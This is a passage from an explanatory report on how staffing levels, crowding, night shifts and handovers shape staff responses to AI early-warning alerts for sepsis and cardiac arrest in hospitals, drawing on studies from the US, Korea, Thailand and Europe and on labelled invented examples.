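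The bundle figures come from incomplete records. The researchers could assess the full bundle for 132 of 206 patients in the all-day hospitals but for only 47 of 199 in the others, and those 47 may not be typical. The counts are also hard to reconcile, because 80 patients in the all-day hospitals received the full bundle, which includes blood cultures, but the paper reports only 70 with timely blood cultures. The all-day hospitals did better on lactate tests and on drugs to raise blood pressure, but not on giving antibiotics on time (57.0%, compared with 58.4% elsewhere).

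The study may also have missed much of the harm from part-day cover, because the researchers measured delay from when the team first recognised the sepsis. If a patient deteriorated while no team was on duty and the team found the problem hours later, those hours did not count towards it.

In the all-day hospitals 35.4% of patients died, compared with 42.7% in the others, a difference that chance could explain. However, more of the all-day hospitals' patients had septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis. After Hyun and colleagues adjusted for severity and other patient characteristics, the odds of death were 43% lower in the all-day hospitals (95% confidence interval 7% to 65%). They did not adjust for other differences between the hospitals, such as nurse staffing, and with only 11 hospitals, a few well-run ones could account for the result.

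### Do alerts help more on short-staffed wards?

None of these studies shows whether an AI system would help more on a well-staffed ward or a short-staffed one. Nurses with fewer patients have more time to respond to an alert, but they are also more likely to notice the problem without one. The invented example below has two wards, each with 100 patients who deteriorate.

| | Well-staffed ward | Short-staffed ward |
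|---|---|---|
| Noticed in time without alerts | 80 | 50 |
| Noticed in time with alerts | 90 | 85 |
| Share of noticed patients treated in time | 90% | 40% |
| Treated in time without alerts | 72 | 20 |
| Treated in time with alerts | 81 | 34 |

The alerts help 14 more patients on the short-staffed ward and 9 more on the other. But if the short-staffed ward could treat only 20% of the patients it noticed, the alerts would help only 7 more there. A hospital therefore can't assume that its worst-staffed wards will gain the most or the least from an early-warning system. In this example, better staffing would help far more than the alerts. With the other ward's staffing and no alerts, the short-staffed ward would treat 72 patients in time instead of 20.

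Short staffing can also make the alerts less accurate, because many early-warning systems rely on vital signs that nurses record. If a nurse has to skip a four-hourly check, the system may be using values that are nearly eight hours old, however often it updates the score. *General ward nurses detection and response to clinical deterioration in three hospitals*, a study on the Kenyan coast, found that poor staffing made it harder to detect deteriorating patients and respond to them. In *Perceptions on the Use of Wearable Sensors and Continuous Monitoring*, surgical staff associated temporary agency workers with missed observations. These are staff members' own accounts. Redfern, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) note in *The association between nurse staffing levels and the timeliness of vital signs* that research on delayed nursing care relies almost entirely on such accounts, but that electronic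 records of vital signs let researchers measure delays objectively.

The problem could be worse for a system such as CONCERN, which raises a patient's risk score when nurses check on the patient more often than usual. Nurses who are worried but have no time for extra checks would leave fewer signs of worry in the record, so the score could be too low on the wards that most need the warning. The trial results don't show whether this happens.

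### Wearable monitors in a London hospital

Wearable sensors avoid missed checks by measuring vital signs continuously, but someone still has to respond. In *Outcomes of Vital Sign Monitoring of an Acute Surgical Cohort*, Iqbal, Joshi and colleagues (2022) tested a chest patch on the acute surgical unit of West Middlesex University Hospital. The system used simple thresholds, not a learned model, and alerted nurses on a mobile device if a patient's heart rate, breathing rate or temperature stayed above a limit for ten minutes.

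The median time before staff acknowledged an alert was 111 minutes, and the longest was almost 36 hours. The system produced only 78 alerts in about ten months, fewer than two a week, so too many alerts can't explain the delays. Alerts this rare may even have been easier to miss, because nurses had little chance to get into the habit of checking the device. In weekly meetings with the researchers, ward managers and senior nurses named poor staffing and sudden, unrewarded changes to their work as obstacles. Iqbal and colleagues also mention a lack of permanent staff.

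Staff also had some reason not to hurry. Of the 58 alerts for which they recorded a response, 36 concerned breathing rate, which the patch often measured badly. None of those 36 led staff to call a senior clinician. With a more accurate sensor, the same number of nurses might therefore have responded more quickly.

The researchers compared 141 patients with 141 similar ones who had worn the patch earlier, when it sent no alerts. Length of stay, intensive care admissions and deaths were similar, but the study was far too small to detect a difference in deaths. The confidence interval for the odds of death ran from 96% lower to 25 times higher. The researchers had planned to recruit at least 600 patients, but the pandemic ended the study early.

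### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can eventually lead to blindness. Thailand had about 1,500 ophthalmologists, 200 of them retina specialists, for about 4.5 million people with diabetes. Google developed a deep-learning system that analyzes photographs of the retina so that patients could get a result without waiting for a specialist.

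Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed eleven Thai clinics and interviewed their nurses, and described an early version of the programme in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. They found that before the clinics had the system, nurses assessed the photographs before sending them to an ophthalmologist, and their ability to do so varied. The system could make readings more consistent, but conditions in the clinics affected its performance, the nurses' work and the patients' experience.

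*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later field study, covers 7,651 patients whom Thai clinics screened between December 2018 and March 2020. In daily use, the system was 94.7% accurate at identifying sight-threatening retinopathy. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients to a specialist, including those whose photographs the system could not grade. Poor cameras or badly lit rooms could therefore lead clinics to refer patients with healthy eyes, using up specialist appointments that the system is supposed to save.

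The number of specialists also limits what accurate screening can achieve. If Thailand screened all 4.5 million people with diabetes once a year and referred the same share, there would be about 1.4 million referrals a year, or roughly 945 for each ophthalmologist. Many of these patients would need only a short examination, but others would need treatment. Retina specialists checked every photograph in the field study as a safety measure, so the study did not test whether the programme could run with less of their time.

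### Crowded emergency departments

A hospital with enough staff on average can still be overwhelmed for a few hours when its emergency department fills up. *The Association between Emergency Department Overcrowding and Delay in Treatment*, a systematic review, describes research in which sepsis patients waited about 5 minutes longer for antibiotics for each 10% increase in the number of patients. If that relationship held at all levels, having 40% more patients than usual would delay antibiotics by about 20 minutes, which could cancel the benefit of an alert that arrived 20 minutes early. In South Korea, *The adverse effect of emergency department crowding on compliance* found that as crowding increased, staff completed each step of sepsis treatment later and fewer patients received every step.

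When the wards are full, admitted patients wait in the emergency department for a bed, which is known as boarding. A ward team is responsible for these patients but may be on another floor, while the emergency staff nearby are looking after new arrivals. Blank, King and colleagues (2024), in *Characteristics, clinical care, and outcomes of sepsis among patients boarding*, studied 4,795 patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department at the University of Michigan, 422 of them while boarding.

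| | Boarding | Under emergency department care |
|---|---|---|
| Received the full sepsis bundle | 25% | 38% |
| Lactate test within three hours | 62% | 94% |
| Median time to antibiotics, if not already started | 142 min | 100 min |
| Died in hospital | 12.3% | 13.1% |

Among patients who had not started antibiotics before they met the criteria for sepsis, those who were boarding waited 42 minutes longer for them than the others did. This delay is easy to miss because boarding patients overall were more likely to have antibiotics within three hours, which was only true because many had started them before they met the criteria. The comparison of waiting times included only 77 boarding patients, and the study was too small to show whether the delay increased deaths.

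When admitted patients board in the emergency department, a system that sends alerts by location will notify emergency staff who are no longer responsible for them. Blank and colleagues suggest that an accurate early-warning system could notify the responsible team directly, although they think current tools need to improve first. Even then, that team may be far from the bedside.

There is very little evidence on whether crowding changes the effect of an AI system. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* analyses how quickly patients received antibiotics after alerts from a sepsis model, and adjusts for the number of emergency visits each month. Patients received antibiotics sooner when the nurse said they would notify a physician immediately. But for each extra thousand visits a month, the estimated change in waiting time ranged from about 13 hours shorter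 to 15 hours longer, which is too wide a range to show whether crowding affected the wait. A monthly total is also a poor measure of crowding, since a department can be quiet in the morning and full by evening.

### Sepsis alerts at the start of COVID-19

The first wave of COVID-19 changed the number of patients in hospital and how ill they were. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* examines alerts from the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model in four health systems during that period. The researchers counted an alert when a patient's score reached 6, up to one per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals' data by the week of each hospital's first COVID-19 patient.

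| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. If each alert took 15 minutes to review, the average hospital's daily review time would have grown from about 10 hours to 14.

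The share of patients with an alert rose partly because hospitals cancelled planned operations, which removed many patients who were unlikely to trigger one. In the week after the first case, hospitals had over 1,200 fewer patients but almost the same number of alerts. But removing low-risk patients can't increase the total number of alerts. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the remaining 6,634 patients would have produced the original 953 alerts a day, and the share would have risen only to about 14%. The additional 410 alerts a day must have come from new patients who were more likely to trigger one, or from higher scores among similar patients.

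More severe illness is a likely cause. In the first wave, over a quarter of patients in hospital with COVID-19 needed intensive care or died. The model may also have become less accurate, because its developers had built it using data from patients without COVID-19. Researchers use the term dataset shift when a model performs worse because the patients it is used on no longer resemble those in its training data.

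The number of alerts alone doesn't show whether patients are sicker or the model is raising more false alarms. Suppose a hospital had 100 alerts a day before the pandemic, 15 of them correct, and now has 143. If 30 of the 143 are correct, its patients are sicker and the alerts are more useful than before, so the hospital needs more people to respond. If only 10 are correct, perhaps because the virus causes fever and fast breathing in patients without sepsis, the hospital should raise the threshold or switch the alerts off. Someone has to check how many flagged patients have sepsis to tell which is happening. The study did not measure the model's accuracy.

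Even a correct sepsis alert could have prompted the wrong treatment. Most hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections, and antibiotics don't treat viruses. A patient with organ failure from COVID-19 might meet the definition of sepsis but not benefit from the usual steps.

The University of Michigan's alert rate was rising when nurses' complaints led it to pause its alerts, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient. In the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that even well-staffed, well-funded hospitals can handle only so many alerts. Pausing them was reasonable if nurses could no longer respond or if most of the extra alerts were false. But if the alerts had become more accurate, the hospital lost a useful warning when its patients were sickest, and a higher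 threshold might have been better. The share of patients with an alert generally rose at larger hospitals, while results were mixed at smaller ones, so a single national rule for pausing alerts would have suited some hospitals badly.

### The doctor shortage in South Korea

In February 2024, the South Korean government announced a large increase in medical school places, and more than 90% of the country's resident physicians resigned in protest. Yoo, Choi and colleagues (2025) report in *Korea’s 2024 reduction in medical research output amid physician residents’ resignation* that residents had made up nearly 40% of the physicians in university hospitals. Pusan National University Hospital cut its working beds from 1,178 to 880.

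The hospital had introduced DeepCARS, an early-warning system for cardiac arrest, three months earlier. The 830 flagged patients in Jang and colleagues' study were in hospital between March 2024 and February 2025, so the whole study took place during the shortage. Each had a score of at least 91, the alert threshold. Physicians actively intervened for 58.9% of these patients. Besides making the 194 decisions to forgo life support, they consulted specialists about 181 patients and moved 114 to intensive care.

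The paper's tables give death rates of 38.2% after an intervention and 1.8% after observation alone, but its abstract gives 34.8% and 9.7%. The tables are almost certainly right, because the 187 and 6 deaths they list add up to the study's total of 193, while the abstract's percentages would mean about 203 deaths.

The study has no comparison period with normal staffing, so it can't show whether the shortage changed how physicians responded, or whether 58.9% is high or low. The researchers also had no data on response times, which a shortage would probably affect first. They conclude that DeepCARS prompted timely decisions and suggest that it proved robust under strain, but the study had no group of patients without the alerts, and physicians might have made the same decisions anyway. VITAL-MD, the trial that Kim and colleagues are running in Korea, is designed to compare patients with and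 without the alerts.

Jang and colleagues also suggest that a threshold of 94 may be better than 91. By their figures, raising the threshold would have cut flagged patients from 830 to about 423, which would appeal to a hospital short of doctors. But about 178 of the patients for whom physicians intervened would no longer have triggered an alert. The researchers chose 94 because it best predicted what physicians did, so it is the right threshold only if physicians were already choosing the right patients.

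*Changes in Patient Characteristics and Early Clinical Outcomes Among Emergency Department–Admitted Inpatients* (Lee and Moon, 2026) compares Severance Hospital in Seoul before and after the resignations, but doesn't study AI. The number of internal medicine physicians fell by 36%, from 344 to 219. Emergency visits fell by 60% over six months, and the admissions in the study fell by 45%, from 5,274 to 2,875. Emergency admissions per physician therefore fell from about 15 to about 13 during the shortage. The work wasn't necessarily lighter, since the patients were sicker and the missing residents had routinely worked more than 80 hours a week. But a hospital that loses a third of its doctors won't necessarily have more alerts per doctor, because it may also admit fewer patients.

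After adjustment for age, sex, other illnesses and diagnosis, the odds of death within 48 hours of admission were 81% higher during the shortage, but the odds of death at any time in hospital were about the same. The increase in early deaths could be due to slower treatment or to more patients arriving close to death. The odds that physicians recorded a decision about life support were also 53% higher. Some of the 194 decisions in Pusan may therefore reflect the shortage, or the sicker patients who came with it, and have little to do with DeepCARS.

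Lee and Moon warn that the stable overall death rate doesn't prove that care stayed as good as before. The hospital transferred more patients elsewhere, and the data don't include their outcomes. Other patients waited longer to be admitted. *Impact of Residents’ Mass Resignation in Cardiovascular Surgery* reports that at one teaching hospital, the number of major heart operations fell from 154 to 65 in the first months of the shortage compared with the same months a year earlier. Over the whole study, the median wait for surgery increased from 17 to 36 days. An early-warning system that monitors only ward patients can't help people who are still waiting for surgery, and a study of its alerts won't count them.

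## Night shifts and shift changes

Even a well-staffed hospital has fewer people working at 3 a.m. than at 3 p.m., and its ward teams change two or three times a day. Staff may therefore respond to the same alert more slowly at some hours than at others.

### How the hour could affect a response

Suppose a ward changes shifts at 7 a.m., and an early-warning system flags a patient at 6:50. The night nurse is preparing to report on several patients, and the day nurse hasn't met any of them. For the next half hour, handover keeps both nurses away from the bedside. If the alert went to the night physician's phone, the physician may leave it for the day team, who may never hear about it.

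At night, fewer nurses and physicians look after the same number of ward patients, and the physician on call may never have met the patient who triggered an alert. Staff grow tired as the night goes on. If the patient looks stable, the physician may leave the decision for the morning round, when the day team reviews everyone.

A task lost between teams during a handover can cause lasting harm, even though handovers take up little of the day. If alerts arrived evenly throughout the day, about 6% would come during two 45-minute handovers, compared with half during a 12-hour night shift.

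Researchers have measured how quickly staff treat patients at different hours, when ward nurses call for help and, in some emergency departments, the number of patients per nurse and per doctor. The studies in this section did not directly measure tiredness, lost alerts or decisions left until morning, so these remain possible explanations.

### Sepsis treatment hour by hour

The most detailed evidence concerns ordinary sepsis care, not AI. Jennifer Ginestra and colleagues (2023) studied 1,672 patients who developed sepsis on the wards of five University of Pennsylvania hospitals between July 2017 and December 2019. For each hour of the day, they estimated the chance that a patient who still needed antibiotics would start them in that hour, adjusting for how long the patient had already waited.

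Healio's *Low likelihood of antimicrobials for sepsis during shift changes, night shifts* (2024) reports that patients' hourly chance of starting antibiotics was lowest around the shift changes at 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. and peaked at 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. It ranged from 3.0% at 7 a.m. to 13.9% at 6 p.m. During the night it fell from 13.4% at 9 p.m. to 3.2% at 6 a.m. If the chance stayed at 13.9%, half of patients would start antibiotics within five hours, but at 3.0% this would take 23 hours.

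The researchers also predicted the typical wait according to when the sepsis began.

| Onset of sepsis | Predicted median time to antibiotics |
|---|---|
| Day shift (7 a.m. to 7 p.m.) | 3.2 hours |
| Night shift (7 p.m. to 7 a.m.) | 12.9 hours |
| 9 p.m., the hour with the shortest wait | 1.3 hours |
| 6 a.m., the hour with the longest wait | 33.2 hours |

Patients whose sepsis began at night waited four times as long as those whose sepsis began during the day. But the hour with the shortest wait was on the night shift, so a hospital that compared only day and night averages would miss how much waits vary during the night.

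### What could explain the delays

In a commentary on the study, Tran, a critical care physician at Northwestern University, suggests four causes: handovers, lower staffing at night, growing fatigue and decisions that wait for morning rounds. The hourly pattern fits some of these better than others.

Low staffing can't fully explain the decline towards dawn, because the night shift starts at 7 p.m. and patients were still very likely to start treatment at 9 p.m. Long hours alone don't explain it either. The day shift also lasts 12 hours, and treatment was most likely to start in its last hour, perhaps because staff were finishing tasks before they left. Night work may be more tiring, though. Leaving decisions for the morning would explain both the decline and the peak after the day team arrived.

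None of this easily explains a 33-hour wait after onset at 6 a.m., when the day team arrives only an hour later. The definition of onset may partly explain it. Tran explains that the researchers dated sepsis from a blood culture, the start of a course of broad-spectrum antibiotics, or new organ dysfunction, whichever came first. A physician who orders a blood culture already suspects an infection and may well order antibiotics at the same time. But organ dysfunction can show up in a routine blood test before anyone suspects an infection, and many hospitals do these tests early in the morning. Some of the 33 hours may therefore be the time it took for the infection to become apparent. Onsets were spread evenly over the day, so morning tests didn't produce an obvious surge of cases, but the mix of the three events could still have varied by hour.

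Ginestra and colleagues did not find higher mortality among patients whose sepsis began at the hours with longer waits, but the delays could still have caused harm. The 320 deaths averaged about 13 for each hour of onset, too few to reveal a moderate difference. The delays followed the same pattern among the sickest patients, so staff were not simply letting milder cases wait.

A handover may also reveal problems. McGrath, MacKenzie and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing rescue performance in a tertiary care medical center*, analysed 4,003 calls for urgent help at a New England hospital between 2011 and 2015. In 77% of them, ward staff asked a critical care nurse to come and assess a patient. These requests peaked just after shift changes, whereas calls to the rapid response team and cardiac arrest calls were less frequent in the early morning and fairly constant for the rest of the day.

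If patients were deteriorating more often at shift changes, the most urgent calls should have peaked too. It seems more likely that incoming nurses noticed problems when they first saw their patients, or that outgoing nurses left the calls to them. The study can't show which explanation is right. If the first is, an early-warning system would benefit, because an alert soon after a handover would reach a nurse who was already checking every patient.

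### Responses to TREWS alerts

The best direct evidence on AI comes from TREWS, the sepsis system at five hospitals around Baltimore and Washington. In 2022, its developers, Katharine Henry, Suchi Saria and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, published an analysis of how staff responded to its alerts between April 2018 and March 2020. Staff eventually evaluated 89% of the alerts, most within three hours, as *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* also reports. An icon in the patient's record shows the alert without interrupting anyone. A clinician can then open a page about the patient and confirm sepsis or dismiss the alert.

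Staff evaluated the alerts within three hours for 3,035 (80%) of the 3,775 sepsis patients who had no antibiotic order when the alert appeared. To study mistaken dismissals, the researchers looked at 2,463 promptly evaluated patients who later received a substantial course of antibiotics, usually at least four days. Staff had dismissed the alerts for 712 of these patients (29%).

The table shows how each condition changed the likelihood of each response after adjusting for the other conditions. A ratio of 1.03 means the response was 3% more likely. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

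| Condition | Evaluated within three hours | Dismissed although the patient had sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert between 7 a.m. and 3 p.m. | 1.03 (1.01 to 1.06) | 1.12 (0.99 to 1.28) |
| Alert between 3 p.m. and 11 p.m. | 0.98 (0.95 to 1.00) | 1.20 (1.09 to 1.33) |
| Alert between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. | 1.01 (0.97 to 1.04) | 1.19 (1.07 to 1.36) |
| Many alerts in the unit in the past 24 hours | 0.94 (0.91 to 0.96) | 1.01 (0.90 to 1.13) |
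| Many admissions to the unit in the past 3 hours | 0.99 (0.96 to 1.03) | 0.98 (0.86 to 1.12) |
| Clinician works in the emergency department | 1.22 (1.14 to 1.32) | 0.47 (0.40 to 0.54) |
| Clinician evaluated another alert in the past 30 days | 1.22 (1.19 to 1.26) | 0.66 (0.56 to 0.73) |

Staff were slightly more likely to evaluate daytime alerts promptly, a difference of two or three evaluations per 100 alerts. Time of day had a larger effect on their decisions, and they were more likely to dismiss alerts for sepsis patients in the evening and at night.

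The size of that difference is uncertain. All three shifts have an adjusted dismissal ratio above 1, which would be impossible if each figure compared one shift with the rest of the day. The unadjusted ratios (0.87, 1.04 and 1.15), which don't have this problem, imply that staff dismissed roughly 26% of sepsis alerts during the day, 30% in the evening and 32% at night. That is about one more alert in every 17 at night than during the day.

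The researchers suggest that a heavier workload could explain the extra dismissals. The number of patients in their emergency departments usually grew through the day and stayed high until 2 or 3 a.m., and dismissing an alert may have seemed quicker than completing the sepsis page. But dismissals were no more common when a unit had recently had more than two alerts or more admissions than its median, though these are rough measures of workload. The study also did not count the staff on duty, and the researchers note that fewer clinicians work overnight.

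It may also matter whether clinicians have had a chance to examine the patient. In interviews with 20 physicians and nurses at one hospital that used TREWS, clinicians said they checked its alerts against what they saw at the bedside. "[The system] can't help you with what it can't see," one emergency physician said. A physician who covers several wards at night may not have seen the patient, and so has less information to check an alert against.

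Dismissing an alert can delay treatment. When staff confirmed sepsis within three hours, the median time from alert to antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter than when they dismissed the alert or did not evaluate it in time. Some of that gap probably exists because staff confirm the most obvious cases, which they would have treated quickly anyway.

Differences between clinicians mattered more than the time of day. Emergency department staff dismissed sepsis alerts about half as often as ward staff, and clinicians who had recently used TREWS dismissed them about a third less often than those who had not. A hospital whose night staff rarely see the alerts might therefore improve their response by giving them practice, without adding anyone to the shift.

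The study probably understates what can go wrong on a ward at night. Most first alerts occurred in emergency departments, so few cases came from wards, where the Pennsylvania delays arose. The study also excluded patients who received antibiotics more than 24 hours after the alert, so it would not have counted a patient who waited 33 hours, the predicted median for 6 a.m. onset in Pennsylvania. Its eight-hour time blocks were too long to show a brief drop in responses around a handover.

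Henry, Saria and Johns Hopkins University are entitled to revenue from licensing TREWS to Bayesian Health, a company that Saria founded and in which she and the university own shares. They therefore had a financial interest in showing that staff used the system. That interest is less of a reason to doubt the finding about evening and night dismissals, because the finding is unflattering to the product.

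### Faster treatment at night

Several studies have found the opposite of the Pennsylvania pattern. You, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Relationship between time of emergency department admission and adherence*, examined 2,049 patients with septic shock at 11 South Korean emergency departments. Staff completed the three-hour sepsis bundle for 34.5% of patients who arrived at night (7 p.m. to 9 a.m.) and 28.0% of daytime arrivals. After adjustment, the odds of completion were 37% higher at night (odds ratio 1.37, 95% confidence interval 1.12 to 1.68). Patients who arrived at night were also more likely to receive antibiotics within three hours.

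There were on average 0.73 patients per nurse at night, compared with 0.95 during the day, and there were also fewer patients per doctor. About 22% of patients died within 28 days in both groups, but a difference would have been hard to detect. Even if completing the bundle cuts deaths by a quarter, as the study's estimate implies, completing it for six or seven more patients in every 100 would prevent fewer than one death per 200 patients.

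*Differences in compliance with Surviving Sepsis Campaign recommendations* (2013) reports a similar result for patients who arrived at a Portuguese hospital with sepsis. Staff completed each part of a six-hour bundle more often overnight, although fewer doctors were on duty and more of them were junior. Doctors first saw patients only 13 minutes sooner at night than by day, but staff completed some steps more than two hours sooner. The researchers think nurses explain the faster care, because nurses take blood and give drugs in Portugal, and the same number of nurses had fewer new patients overnight.

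Daytime routines can also slow treatment. Helou, van der Sijs and colleagues (2025), in *The feasibility of antimicrobial lead time as process and quality indicator*, measured the time between a physician's order and the first dose for 1,000 patients with infections at a Rotterdam hospital. The median was 101 minutes for orders between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., 56 minutes in the evening and 36 minutes after midnight. During the day, nurses often waited until their next scheduled medication round to give the drug. At night, staff mostly dealt with urgent cases and did not wait.

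The hospital's software caused some of the longest delays. It scheduled once-daily drugs for 8 a.m., usually the next morning, unless the physician changed the time. The nine longest delays, of 18 to 24 hours, all involved once-daily drugs. Only 65 of the patients had sepsis, so the day and night figures mostly describe less urgent infections. The median wait for patients with sepsis was 16 minutes.

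*Association between time-to-antibiotics and clinical outcomes in neutropenic fever* (2026) covers patients who developed a fever after a stem cell transplant, while they had too few white blood cells to fight infection. Antibiotics took longer than an hour for 66.5% of fevers that began between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., compared with 50.7% of those that began at night. The researchers suspect, from the timing alone, that scans, dialysis and fixed times for antibiotics delayed treatment during the day, but they had no consistent record of the reasons for delay.

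### Why the results differ

The studies measured different patients and different parts of the wait.

| Patients | What the researchers measured | Slower period |
|---|---|---|
| Ward patients who developed sepsis in Pennsylvania | Onset to antibiotics | Late night and shift changes |
| Septic shock patients in Korean emergency departments | Completion of treatment within three hours | Day |
| Patients who arrived with sepsis in Portugal | Completion of treatment within six hours | Day |
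| Hospital patients with any infection in Rotterdam | Order to first dose | Day |
| Transplant patients with a fever | Fever to antibiotics | Day |

The type of department probably explains much of this. When fewer people come to an emergency department overnight, the staff on duty have more time for each of them. But a ward still has nearly all its patients at 3 a.m., so each member of a smaller night team has more patients to look after. The Chicago radiology department was more like the emergency department. Outside working hours, its queue was shorter and its triage device could save little time.

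At the TREWS hospitals, patients who had arrived during the day were often still in the emergency department late in the evening, so counting only new arrivals would underestimate the night team's work.

The type of patient matters as well. Septic shock is hard to miss, and staff who look after transplant patients know that any fever may be an emergency. In these cases, staff mainly need enough time to give a familiar treatment. Sepsis that develops gradually after a patient has spent a week on a ward is harder to recognise, particularly if nurses check less often at night.

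The Rotterdam figures also leave out the wait for a physician to order antibiotics, which may account for the longest delays at night. If a patient deteriorates at 2 a.m., the physician waits until 8 a.m. to order antibiotics, and a nurse gives them 30 minutes later, the patient has waited six and a half hours. A hospital that measures from the order records half an hour. The Pennsylvania and Rotterdam results could therefore both be true of the same ward.

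These explanations are untested, because none of the studies compared wards and emergency departments in the same hospitals while also recording how many staff were on duty each hour. The explanations suggest that at night an early-warning system would help most with patients whose decline nobody has noticed, and less with those whose physician already knows but is waiting for the morning round.

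### AI alerts when the response team is off duty

Few studies analyse AI alerts by hour of the day. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* (2026) analyses responses by hour, but it covers ordinary alerts such as vaccination reminders, and 97% of these appeared between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m.

A more relevant study tested DeepCARS, the cardiac arrest system that the Pusan hospital also used. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) followed ward patients at Inha University Hospital in Incheon throughout 2023. Some of the researchers work for VUNO, which makes the system. Staff reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours in 1,409 of the 2,906 admissions that triggered an alert. In this group, 1.06% of patients had a cardiac arrest on the ward and 1.70% died in hospital,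 compared with 2.07% and 2.74% of patients for whom staff did not respond in that time.

The hospital's response team worked only from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays, excluding holidays, or at most 55 of the 168 hours in a week. It was away for 13 hours between weekday shifts and at least 61 hours over a weekend, which is longer than the 24-hour limit for counting a response. Ward staff could still respond, but Park and colleagues acknowledge that many patients in the group without a response were admitted when the team was off duty and staffing was limited. They say it is unclear whether this affected the result.

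In an invented example, 1,000 alerts come while the team is on duty and 1,000 while it is off duty, and responding to an alert has no effect. The risk of cardiac arrest is 1% when the team is on duty and 2% when it is off duty, because fewer staff are then present to deal with other problems. Staff respond to 70% of alerts when the team is on duty and 30% when it is off duty.

| | Staff responded | Staff did not respond |
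|---|---|---|
| Alerts in team hours | 700 | 300 |
| Alerts at other times | 300 | 700 |
| Cardiac arrests | 13 | 17 |
| Share with a cardiac arrest | 1.3% | 1.7% |

In the example, responding appears to prevent almost a quarter of cardiac arrests, even though it has no effect. The gap in Incheon was larger, with a 46% lower risk after adjustment, so this mechanism would have to be stronger there to explain all of it. The researchers adjusted for the day of the week patients were admitted, but not for the hour of the alert. They also found far worse outcomes when staff took 20 to 24 hours to respond than when they took less than four. This may show that delay is dangerous, but the longest delays may also have occurred mostly when few staff were on duty.

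Checking the model's accuracy would probably not reveal any of this. Kim and colleagues report that earlier research confirmed DeepCARS's performance both when response teams were on duty and when they were not. But a correct warning at 2 a.m. on a Sunday still has to reach someone who can act on it. In Hyun and colleagues' study, hospitals with all-day response teams completed the sepsis bundle more often. To separate the effect of a response from the effect of the time of day, researchers would need to compare patients whose alerts came at the same time of day and with the same staff available.

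## Measures of success that take working conditions into account

A hospital with an early-warning system has to decide whether to keep it, change it or switch it off. *AI Monitoring*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) in the United States, gives an example where a good AUROC could have led to the wrong decision. A model that predicted which heart failure patients would return to hospital met the usual AUROC standard, but when an oversight committee asked about its high-risk flags, it learned that fewer than half were correct. IHI recommends tracking patient outcomes and staff use as well as accuracy.

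The five measures below are for an alert system and take working conditions into account. T is a time limit the hospital sets in advance, such as three hours.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Review rate | Alerts reviewed within T ÷ all alerts |
| Timely treatment rate | Patients with the condition who receive the right treatment within T ÷ all patients with the condition |
| Time to action | Median of (time of treatment − time of alert) |
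| Outcome difference | Death rate with the system − death rate of similar patients without it |
| Cost to others | False alerts reviewed × time per review, and other patients' average wait with the system − their average wait without it |

### Weaknesses of each measure

The review rate shows whether staff use a system at all, and it is the easiest measure to calculate because the software records when someone responds to an alert. TREWS had a review rate of 89%, compared with the 6% to 45% typical of other systems, according to *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021), an early version of the analysis of staff responses to TREWS. Mirugwe reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's sepsis alerts in 2023.

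The review rate leaves out patients whom the system missed, and it doesn't measure whether the reviewer made the right decision. Of the 9,805 patients with sepsis at the TREWS hospitals, the system flagged 8,033, and staff confirmed sepsis in 5,388. That is 55% of all the patients who had it, much lower than the 89% review rate. The 55% doesn't measure how many patients received treatment either, since staff can treat sepsis without confirming an alert.

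The timely treatment rate includes patients the system missed, so it is closer to what matters to patients. However, it also counts patients staff would have treated in time without the software. A hospital therefore needs to compare it with the rate on similar wards without alerts, or at least with the rate in the months before the launch. Someone also has to decide afterwards who had the condition and when it began. Surveyed clinicians would have started antibiotics about seven hours before patients met the formal definition of sepsis, so a three-hour limit measured from when patients met that definition could count very late treatment as prompt.

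Time to action can be shortest when alerts are least useful. If an alert arrives just as a doctor is ordering antibiotics, the time to action is close to zero, but the alert has changed nothing. Leaving out patients who are never treated, because they have no treatment time to record, also makes the median look shorter. A hospital can avoid both problems by measuring from the onset of the condition as well as from the alert, and by counting untreated patients as exceeding the time limit.

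Deaths matter most, but they are few and depend on many things besides the alert. Linking predictions to later outcomes also takes a lot of work, as IHI points out, and many researchers don't attempt it. Only three of the 11 studies in the review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* looked beyond accuracy to the effects on care or patients.

The time that alerts take from other patients is hard to measure because nurses don't log it. Net benefit gives each false alert a weight, but it doesn't show whose care was delayed. Little time spent on alerts can also be a bad sign, because staff may be ignoring them.

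### A day and night comparison

Suppose a hospital aims to give at least 70% of its sepsis patients the right treatment within three hours. The table shows invented results for one month, with each review taking 15 minutes.

| | Day (7 a.m. to 7 p.m.) | Night (7 p.m. to 7 a.m.) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 480 | 160 | 640 |
| Alerts reviewed within three hours | 456 (95%) | 112 (70%) | 568 (89%) |
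| Patients with sepsis | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Flagged by the system | 120 (80%) | 40 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| Treated correctly within three hours | 126 (84%) | 19 (38%) | 145 (72.5%) |
| Median time from alert to treatment | 60 min | 220 min | 75 min |
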